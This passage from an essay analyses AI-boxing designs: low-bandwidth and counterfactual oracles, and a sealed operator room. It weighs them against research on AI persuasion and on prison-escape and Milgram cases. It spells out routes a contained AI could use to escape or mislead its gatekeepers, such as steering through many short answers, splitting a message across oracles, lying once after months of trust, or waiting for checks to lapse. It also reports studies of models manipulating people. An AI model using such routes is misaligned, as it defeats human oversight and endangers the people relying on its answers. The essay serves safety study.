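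Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case rather than estimating how persuasive an AI could be. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one message it could send that would lead to its release. If unrestricted, it will always send that message. They assume that superpersuasion is possible, but only as a safety margin, since a design that is safe under these conditions should also be safe if no such message exists.

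Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of permitted answers, which in the extreme case are "yes" and "no". A user could give it a list of companies and ask which one's shares will do best next week. If its choice ranks r-th among n companies, it receives a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The engineer could also give it a list of compounds. To judge its choice fairly, she could test it alongside a compound picked at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest for research projects.

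The design depends on people being able to recognise a safe list. They might inspect every item, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and keep every answer shorter than that. Nobody knows that length, and a later section discusses how to choose a limit anyway. Another problem is that an answer can make itself true. If investors hear that the oracle has picked a company, they may buy its shares and push up the price, so that the oracle partly decides the outcome it was supposed to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

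They also count an answer as dangerous only if it leads to escape, so a list of compounds that includes a poison could easily pass as safe.

### How small messages add up

Suppose the laboratory sets the tightest possible daily cap, one bit. Over ten years the AI could still send about 3,650 bits, or roughly 600 words of English, which is more than the engineer's model may write in a day.

The AI would have trouble using those bits to write a letter, though. The engineer would have to record the answers in order and think of decoding them as text. The AI would also be choosing each answer to fit its letter instead of her question, so about half of its answers would be wrong. To anyone who checked even a few dozen, they would look no more accurate than coin flips.

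Steering the project would be easier. In Twenty Questions, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one object from about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If each of the engineer's questions builds on the last answer, the AI could lead her to one research plan among a million in 20 days. It could answer most of the questions honestly and lie only on the few where the harmful plan differs from the best one.

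Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how checking each answer separately can fail. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a reply needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the reply and another for the second. Each oracle has 32 possible messages, all of them safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If both oracles would benefit from being released, each could supply half of a dangerous message.

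The remedy is for the laboratory to verify the first half, give the reward, and shut that oracle down before consulting the other. This works when people can check half an answer without the rest, which is often impossible. A chemist who has only five bits of a compound's number on a list has nothing she can test.

Resets help for a similar reason. If the laboratory wipes the AI's memory after every answer and rewards it for that answer alone, the AI can't remember what it has learned about the engineer and has no reason to give up reward today for a plan that would succeed next year. But the engineer remembers the earlier answers, and after a hundred good ones she will trust the next one more.

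If a different person reads each answer, nobody builds up trust in the AI over a year, and nobody sees all the pieces of a message that works only as a whole. But research usually requires someone to combine the readers' notes, and that person is in much the same position as a single gatekeeper.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of an answer. The oracle gets a reward only when no human sees what it wrote. After it answers a question, a random process usually shuts it down with no reward, and then people read the answer. Occasionally the process triggers an "erasure" instead, in which an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the actual outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

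The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, the best answer under this rule is 15. An answer that persuades someone to open the box gets no reward, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) says this removes the oracle's incentive to influence the actual world, since the actual world no longer affects its reward.

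To test the idea, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 produced a profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could announce 10.5 for the same company and be right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the profits companies would make if nobody saw its predictions. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased, but not when they were published.

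The main limitation of the design is that the answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it, and people then read it, which can make the prediction wrong. For warnings, this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that anyone who asks about future risks hopes to prevent them, and so wants the prediction to turn out false. The paper also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

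The original design also needs an automatic judge that the oracle can't manipulate, and questions that the judge can settle. If the engineer asks whether a treatment will work, the laboratory has to be ready to test it after an erasure, without knowing what the oracle said. No one may ask a second oracle the question after an erasure, because the first might then predict what happens once people have heard the second one's answer.

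### Sealing the operator in

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes sealing a human operator in a room with the computer. The operator reads the AI's messages, types replies and gives it rewards. The AI tries to maximise its reward for the current session only. Pressing the button to open the door ends the session, and the AI gets zero reward for every remaining step.

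This gives the AI a reason not to talk its way out. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the session's rewards are already final, so taking over the world would earn it no reward. Talking the operator into leaving early would reduce its reward.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) point out a gap in their own argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, which someone can alter later. The AI might therefore consider tricking the operator into starting something outside that would eventually change the stored number. To discourage this, they make the AI favour models of the world that use little memory during a session. They multiply a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every extra cell of memory it needs. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three more cells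 starts with a thousandth of the weight.

A model that tracks the outside world should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. If this is true of every sufficiently accurate model, the AI becomes almost certain to eventually settle on models in which meddling outside brings no reward as β approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, which is suggestive but far from proof. The guarantee covers only the long run, so it doesn't protect the operator in the early sessions. Nobody could build the AI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

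Like the counterfactual oracle, the sealed room works by changing what the AI stands to gain. Both designs fail if the AI doesn't pursue the reward its designers specified. An AI that had come to want escape as an end in itself would not be deterred by the lack of reward, and neither design limits what it could write to the person reading its messages.

Even if everything works, the operator decides the reward, so the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and needs to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but don't regard such deception as dangerous, because people can notice the bad answers and adjust the system until it improves. That is reasonable for a flawed essay, but much less reassuring when the operator gives chemists a recipe for a drug. The wrong compound could harm a patient even though the AI may have had no interest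 in what happened after the operator left the room.

The same can happen with one bit. If the engineer asks whether a compound is safe to give to 200 patients and the AI mistakenly answers "yes", the harm depends on the compound, the dose and the number of patients, and a cap on the answer's length doesn't limit any of these.

Caplan gives a reason to think advice alone usually does less damage than people fear. Discussing biological weapons in the same interview, he argued that good ideas don't get anyone very far without laboratories and materials, just as one person with perfect blueprints couldn't build a nuclear bomb from what is available in their home town. This is a fair point about an AI advising a stranger on the internet, but it doesn't apply to the engineer, whose employer already has a laboratory and chemists waiting for the answer.

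She has more control over the question. If she asks which of 1,024 compounds to try first on cells in a dish, the model can send ten bits instead of one, but a wrong answer will usually waste only a few weeks of work.

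## Experiments that measure how far AI can persuade people

A boxed AI's influence depends on how readers respond as well as on how much it is allowed to say. Researchers have measured such responses in more than 100,000 conversations, though none of the participants were guarding a dangerous AI. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a persuader for about ten minutes, and rate it again. A control group chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in points. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved.

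### AI against champion debaters

Early experiments mostly compared AI with ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people hold short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

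Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for humans who could persuade people better than AI. They ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The first three were about British policy issues, and listeners weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

The human persuaders included the top 87 people from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Another 56 were debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

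| Persuader | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

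No individual human did better than the AI's average. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Of the listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

Publicly available models have therefore arguably achieved superpersuasion in the narrow setting of typed conversations with strangers about policy. But the experiments didn't include politicians, experienced salespeople or the listeners' own friends as persuaders, and nobody could be seen or heard.

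### An AI held to human length and speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed for one group of listeners. The AI's lead over the coached debaters in that group fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

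This is the closest anyone has come to testing an output cap on persuasion. In chess terms, the researchers found a handicap at which the AI is evenly matched with some of the world's best debaters.

The word limit cut the AI's output by more than four-fifths but reduced its persuasive effect by only about 30%. Conversations under the limit averaged 6.4 exchanges, so at 55 words a reply the AI wrote about 350 words in total, compared with about 1,900 without the limit. The engineer's model, with 500 words a day, could hold one of these shortened conversations every day.

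It would need her to reply between messages, though. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported earlier experiments that compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The results imply that the fixed message moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The professional canvassers moved people by about the same number of points in live conversation a year later, although on different issues.

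Neither restriction reduced persuasion nearly as much as losing a queen weakened Stockfish. If these results carried over to gatekeepers, a cap of a few hundred words would make a persuader weaker but far from harmless. They may not carry over, because a harder request could need more words. A few striking facts may be enough to raise someone's support for a policy, but someone asked to break a rule will have objections, and answering them takes more words.

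The experiment also can't separate the effect of length from that of speed, since the researchers restricted both at once. Leela's developers had trained it to play with missing pieces, but the researchers only instructed the models to write briefly. The models followed this instruction so loosely that the researchers had to adjust the target length every day.

### Facts matter more than knowing the listener

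The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well. Listeners were very poor at spotting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

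The 2025 experiments, with 76,977 people and 707 political issues, support the same conclusion. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Some methods that sound more psychological, such as reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

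This is somewhat reassuring to anyone who worries that an AI will find the one message that works on a particular gatekeeper. But the information was mostly the listener's opinions and basic facts such as age and political party, and an AI that had talked with the engineer for months would know far more about her.

However, an AI may not need to understand people to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 in a game where the persuader wins by revealing some facts about three proposals and holding back others. In one version, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, and the persuader had to find out what it knew and wanted. Humans did moderately well, while o3 did no better than chance. But when the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, significantly so when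 it could see what the target knew and wanted.

A gatekeeper who reacted as strictly as the program would have defeated o3, but people are open to rhetoric and like to cooperate. (o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at drawing out what a listener thinks.)

The 2025 experiments also tested whether developers can train a model to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Sceptics are therefore at least partly wrong to say that nobody can score persuasion well enough to train it.

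The same method added less than one point to the leading commercial models. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They projected that using a hundred times more computing power for training would add only about 3 points. Persuasive skill appears to have diminishing returns, but a ten-minute conversation about a policy may not leave room for a larger effect, even if people could be moved much further in other ways.

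### Donations, petitions and small sums of money

To release an AI, a person has to act, and people often agree with something without acting on it. In the fourth experiment of their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI's lead is 14.7p in the revised paper, compared with 10.8p in Clark's summary of an earlier version.

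Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on a separate website, using their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at producing signatures, although it still increased the share who signed.

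The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly getting willing people to act. It also seems to have less influence when acting takes more effort. When people could raise extra money by clicking up to 100 times, the AI added an average of only 2.3 clicks, and even that effect depended on one of the eight petitions.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with a larger possible prize. Participants talked to GPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody, then decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They liked the AI's advice better than the human advice, but neither changed how much they chose to give. This is weaker evidence against persuasion than it seems, because an adviser isn't necessarily trying to increase the donation.

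*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial aimed specifically at manipulation, in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as pushing someone towards a particular investment fund, food supplement or view on a policy. People in the comparison group read cards that argued for the same thing. Afterwards, participants could put a small bonus towards their choice.

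The AI beat the cards by the widest margin on investments and did worst on health. In some conditions the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, these instructions raised the share of its replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but they usually didn't make the AI more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. An AI that threatened or guilt-tripped the engineer might therefore do worse than one that calmly explained why she should trust it.

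The weak result on health is only mildly reassuring for someone reading a chemistry report, because the supplements were fictitious, the cards were unusually persuasive in that part of the trial, and the model's built-in caution about medical topics may have made it less persuasive.

One experiment puts people in a position a little like a gatekeeper's. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants had an imaginary $100 and instructions not to give it away easily. An AI had ten rounds to manipulate them into handing some of it over. People who had first spent about 15 minutes learning how language models work, by playing the part of one in training, were less susceptible. But everyone knew the money wasn't real, and the AI-box games have the same weakness.

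### Warnings and broken trust

Gatekeepers would normally know they were dealing with an AI, but that alone seems to protect people very little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports, however, that when people were told a chatbot was trying to persuade them, its effect fell by 6.8 points and they argued back more. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut the effect by about half.

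A boxed AI's gatekeeper would get repeated training and a much stronger warning than this brief one. But half of the effect remained after the brief warning, and nobody has tested whether more training would remove the rest.

People can also learn from a persuader's mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

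In 67.5% of cases, participants chose the answer Claude was pushing, compared with 59.9% for human partners. When the partner was pushing the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. These last two rates overstate the persuasion, because people working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. When Claude was deceptive, participants' accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, from about 70% to 55%, compared with a fall of about 8 points when human partners were deceptive.

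Claude's advantage started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. It dropped most sharply after someone had seen through Claude, which the researchers defined as staying at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, people followed Claude's suggestions 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Human persuaders lost almost no influence when they were caught, but people had trusted them less to begin with. Even after being caught, Claude was about as persuasive as they were.

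A laboratory could ask the AI questions whose answers the laboratory already knows, so that it might catch a lie early. But Claude had to deceive people about half the time in the quiz, whereas a boxed AI could tell the truth for months and lie once, leaving its gatekeeper no earlier lie to learn from. The quiz takers could also check each suggestion against their general knowledge, which doesn't help a chemist assess a new compound.

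An AI may need only a week to build enough trust to get people to do what it asks, at least when they don't know it is an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment modelled on romance scams, in which people exchanged messages for seven days with a human or an AI without knowing which. They trusted the AI more, and 46% of them later did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators.

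### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, while the others had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of the latter group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

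The researchers measured how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that people seldom saw the hidden arguments. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But low exposure can't explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect among people who did receive the arguments was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. A typical hidden attempt contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more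 than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest.

Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some people had last seen a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant a chance to make such an argument within a day of that survey, the effect of the hidden arguments was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still well below that of the open conversation.

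The subtle attempt didn't stay hidden, either. People with the altered assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The open conversation was a far more obvious attempt to persuade and still worked much better, so noticing such an attempt evidently doesn't stop it from succeeding.

This suggests that dropping occasional remarks about network access into chemistry reports would be a poor way for a boxed AI to get released. The results are less reassuring about bad advice, because the assistant in the experiment had to wait for people to mention the economy, while the engineer asks the boxed AI about chemistry every morning and reads the whole answer.

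### Are people hard to move?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. He reasons that if what listeners heard had regularly harmed them, they would have stopped listening, so humans must have evolved ways to tell useful messages from harmful ones. People compare a claim with what they already believe, look for good reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. On this view, propaganda and advertising mostly fail, or succeed with people who already agreed.

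Election campaigns are a good test because they spend heavily on persuasion. Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the eight-week experiment, and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on which candidate people choose in American general elections.

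The AI experiments fit parts of Mercier's account. Warnings reduce persuasion, and quiz takers trusted Claude less after catching it in a mistake. But people could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims. They seem to be better at judging a source than at judging one claim among 37. Being able to judge a source helps a gatekeeper who has good reason to distrust the AI. But a chemist who has seen the AI give 50 correct answers will rate it as an excellent source, and then has to rely on judging its individual claims.

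The small effects of political campaigns are also weaker evidence about a gatekeeper than they seem. Voters ignore most leaflets and adverts, hear from the other side, and usually chose a party long ago. The engineer, by contrast, reads the AI's messages as part of the job, and there may be no rival AI arguing that the cable should stay unplugged.

A better reason for optimism is that persuasion fades. One month after the 2025 conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with listeners from their policy experiments, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Fading doesn't prevent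 harm when someone acts on a wrong answer the same day. A laboratory that required a month's delay between a gatekeeper's decision and the release could benefit from it, but only if the AI couldn't keep arguing its case during that month.

People who expect trouble from slightly superhuman persuasion reply that small effects can be enough. One percentage point can decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious argument when applied to chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

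For a boxed AI with one listener, being slightly more persuasive than a human matters most if a human could already succeed fairly often. Suppose a coached debater had a 1% chance of talking a gatekeeper into release, and the AI's chance were about 1.4 times as high, matching the ratio of their effects on opinions. Over 100 independent conversations, the chance of at least one release would rise from 63% to about 76%. Most of that risk comes from the number of conversations, and the AI's extra skill adds fairly little. If the debater's chance were one in a million, the same advantage would hardly matter.

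### From average opinions to one gatekeeper

No experiment has measured either of those chances. The participants had agreed to take part and had no duty to refuse. Many didn't know what the persuader wanted, and they usually stood to lose at most a pound or a few dollars. An engineer who plugs in the cable breaks a rule she understands and risks her job, and possibly much more. The effects on clicking were small, and petition signatures were concentrated among existing supporters, which suggests that persuasion weakens as requests become more demanding or less welcome. But researchers haven't tested requests nearly as serious as releasing an AI.

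Averages can also hide the people who matter most, those who are easily persuaded. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI, then sorted 84 of these records into two groups. In one group of 44, opinions had hardly changed by the end, while in the other group of 40 they had changed about 11 times as much on average. Such sorting methods will produce two groups even if people vary smoothly, but the spread is still very wide. In the quiz, too, some people followed Claude's suggestions only 10% of the time and others followed every one.

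An average effect of 13 points could therefore come from many people who barely respond and some who respond a great deal. The universal claim is true only if the AI can persuade even the people who barely respond, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it can. For the gatekeeper claim, it is enough to persuade one highly responsive person whose job lets them release the AI. A laboratory could screen for susceptibility, but someone who resists arguments about tax policy won't necessarily resist a promise to save their child.

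The experiments also used current or slightly older models, mostly instructed to argue from facts. A far more capable AI might find methods that none of these models tried. The diminishing gains from scale and training are evidence against a sudden jump in the kind of persuasion tested, but they don't rule out a different kind.

Better experiments could close some of the gap. Researchers could pay people a substantial sum for refusing a specific request, tell them exactly what the AI wants, and vary the amount and the word limit. The results would show how susceptibility changes with each, similar to the break-even ratings in chess. Ethics boards wouldn't allow experiments with acts that would cause real harm, which is why Akbulut and colleagues had to invent their charities, funds and supplements. Evidence about costly and forbidden acts has to come from outside the laboratory, including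 from cases of persuasion by telephone.

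## Prisoners and telephone callers who talked people into things

Prisons offer evidence about persuading people to take forbidden risks, because helping a prisoner escape is a serious crime and staff who do it can be imprisoned themselves. Sceptics of superpersuasion cite prisons in response to people impressed by the AI-box games. Prisoners are about as clever as their guards, see them every day and badly want to leave, yet they generally can't talk their way out, even though prison security is far from perfect. Sceptics argue that if ordinary institutions can hold a human-level intelligence, boxing a human-level AI can't be very hard.

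### How often prisoners get out

American state prisons reported 14,307 escapes in 1994, according to Slate's *How often do prisoners escape* (2001). This figure is weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears, because many of these people walked away from minimum-security sites, where there was little to stop them. Federal prisons held more than 115,000 prisoners in 1999 and had one escape that year, the only one in four years. That is very roughly one escape for every 400,000 years that people spent in federal prison.

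Lyons (1997), in *Inmate Escape Incidents 1992-1996*, counted 71 escapes from New York prisons over five years, 75% from minimum-security prisons and only 8%, or about six, from maximum-security ones. The total fell to 36 in the next five years, as Lyons (2002) reports in *Inmate Escape Incidents 1997-2001*. National totals are less reliable. KXXV's *How common are prison escapes in the US* points out that the country has no central database and that official counts don't distinguish between types of escape, so nobody can say how many involved a prisoner winning over a member of staff.

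Still, if about one prisoner a year escapes from New York's maximum-security prisons by any method, the sceptics are right that very few talk their way out. But one of the exceptions gives some reason to doubt that this is because prison staff are hard to persuade.

### The escape from Clinton

On 6 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in the far north of New York State, by cutting through their cell walls and a steam pipe. State officials said nobody had escaped from the prison before. A year later, the state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report on the escape. Her investigators carried out more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*.

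Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* describes how the men got their tools. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian employee, supervised the tailor shop where both worked. She gave them hacksaw blades, and a guard, Gene Palmer, smuggled them tools from her, hidden in frozen meat. ABC7 New York's *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico* adds that she brought Matt a road atlas and called about renting cabins in Vermont.

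In return, the men offered her attention and the prospect of another life. Mitchell later said they had enticed her into a fantasy. She sent Sweat love notes and had sexual encounters with Matt. Sweat said he wrote back only to "placate her", according to the television station WTSP's report on the Inspector General's findings. The plan was for Matt to kill Mitchell's husband, who also worked at the prison, and for her to flee to Mexico with both men.

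All this took months. Officials were already looking into Mitchell's relationship with Sweat in February 2015, four months before the escape, but failed to interview the relevant witnesses. Sweat then spent 85 nights working in the tunnels under the prison.

Any of several routine checks could have stopped him. Officers at the front gate were supposed to search employees' bags but didn't. They seldom used the metal detectors, according to WBFO's *NYS prisons blasted in Inspector General report* (2016). In March, guards searched Matt's cell and apparently missed a large hole in the wall. Nobody carried out the regular tunnel inspections. Mitchell had long had a reputation for getting too friendly with inmates, but her supervisor kept her in the tailor shop, blaming staff shortages and production pressures.

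The night counts are the most striking failure. Officers had to look into each cell until they saw "skin and breathing or other movement", according to the report quoted in Newser's *Key to Inmates' Storied Escape* (2016). More than 400 counts took place, at least on paper, during the weeks when Sweat was leaving his cell, and none caught him. If each count had independently had even a 1% chance of catching him, his chance of getting past all 400 would have been under 2% (0.99⁴⁰⁰), so the counts must have been almost useless.

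The officers apparently skipped their rounds without being talked into it. "We got lazy," one officer, Ronald Blair, told investigators. The prisoners noticed and chose a night when Blair was on duty. A laboratory whose model has behaved perfectly for two years could similarly let its precautions slip, and a patient AI would only need to work out when that had happened.

Mitchell did refuse one request. She was supposed to meet the men outside with a vehicle, a gun and camping gear, but she backed out. Her refusal fits the experiments in which people became harder to persuade as the AI asked more of them, but by then the men already had the blades they needed. Without transport, they hid in empty hunting cabins. A Border Patrol agent shot Matt dead on 26 June, and a state trooper shot and captured Sweat two days later.

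### What the prison comparison supports

Clinton is weak evidence for the gatekeeper claim, because the men had months of contact with Mitchell, in person, and could offer her sex and companionship. An AI that can only send text could copy nothing except Sweat's notes. (They do show that a writer can keep up someone's affection without meaning a word of it.)

Clinton also shows why low escape rates are weak evidence of how hard prison staff are to persuade. Mitchell had no power to release anybody, so even with her help, the men had to spend months cutting their way out. Prisons stay secure partly because a prisoner who wins over one employee still faces other doors and officers. The engineer in the locked room, by contrast, can plug in the cable in a few seconds, unless the laboratory requires a colleague to agree.

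Escape figures also leave out the favours staff do for prisoners short of letting them go. After the Clinton escape, investigators found that guards and other employees had been smuggling contraband into the prison on a large scale. Two years later, there was another improper relationship at the prison between an inmate and a civilian worker. In response, the Inspector General carried out surprise inspections at four state prisons and found officers asleep and basement doors unlocked (BTPM, 2018). A boxed AI could likewise get many favours from its gatekeepers without ever being counted as released.

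The essay *Intelligence is not magic but your threshold for magic is* cites the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán as proof that boxing fails, since his empire kept running while he was in prison. A reply points out that his brother was running it, and that associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Sergei Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, is a better example of persuasion. He converted his prison guards to his cause and used them to contact a revolutionary group outside. The group reportedly left him in prison only because an escape would have interfered with its plan to assassinate the tsar. However, Nechayev was able to persuade his guards in person and over a long period.

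### Milgram's experimenter leaves the room

The best-known evidence on giving orders from a distance comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Milgram (1963) told volunteers they were helping with a study of punishment and memory. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a learner in another room. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram recorded the strongest shock each volunteer gave before refusing, up to 450 volts.

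Milgram ran 23 versions, most of them with 40 volunteers. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way in several versions, which is 65%. In another version, the experimenter explained the task, was called away and left a telephone number. Only 9 of 40 then went all the way, or 22.5%. (People often quote 21%, which is slightly too low.)

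With groups this small, the true fall could be between about 23 and 62 percentage points. Results varied even when nothing important changed. When Milgram repeated one version with different actors, the number who went to the end dropped from 26 to 20. But chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 26 to 9.

The cause of the fall is less clear, because the experimenter's departure limited how he could communicate and also left the volunteers unwatched, which makes it easier to stop. These volunteers had also already met him, so a stranger they knew only by telephone might have had less success. In a similar version, the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 volunteers obeyed to the end, compared with 9 when they could only telephone him. That difference may well be due to chance.

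Haslam and colleagues also pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 people, to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Distance from the experimenter cut the odds of full obedience by about two-thirds. Starting from 65%, that would leave about 37%, a smaller drop than in the telephone version. However, this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of distance cleanly, because in two of the four versions they counted as distant, an actor posing as another volunteer stayed in the room and took over.

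Seeing others refuse reduced obedience even more than distance did. When two other teachers, both actors, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the end. When the experimenter let volunteers choose the shock level themselves, only 1 of 40 did. According to a 2014 Social Science Space summary of the analysis, obedience is strongest when authorities give concrete orders, agree with one another and stay close. A colleague who openly refuses may help a gatekeeper resist more than a narrow channel would.

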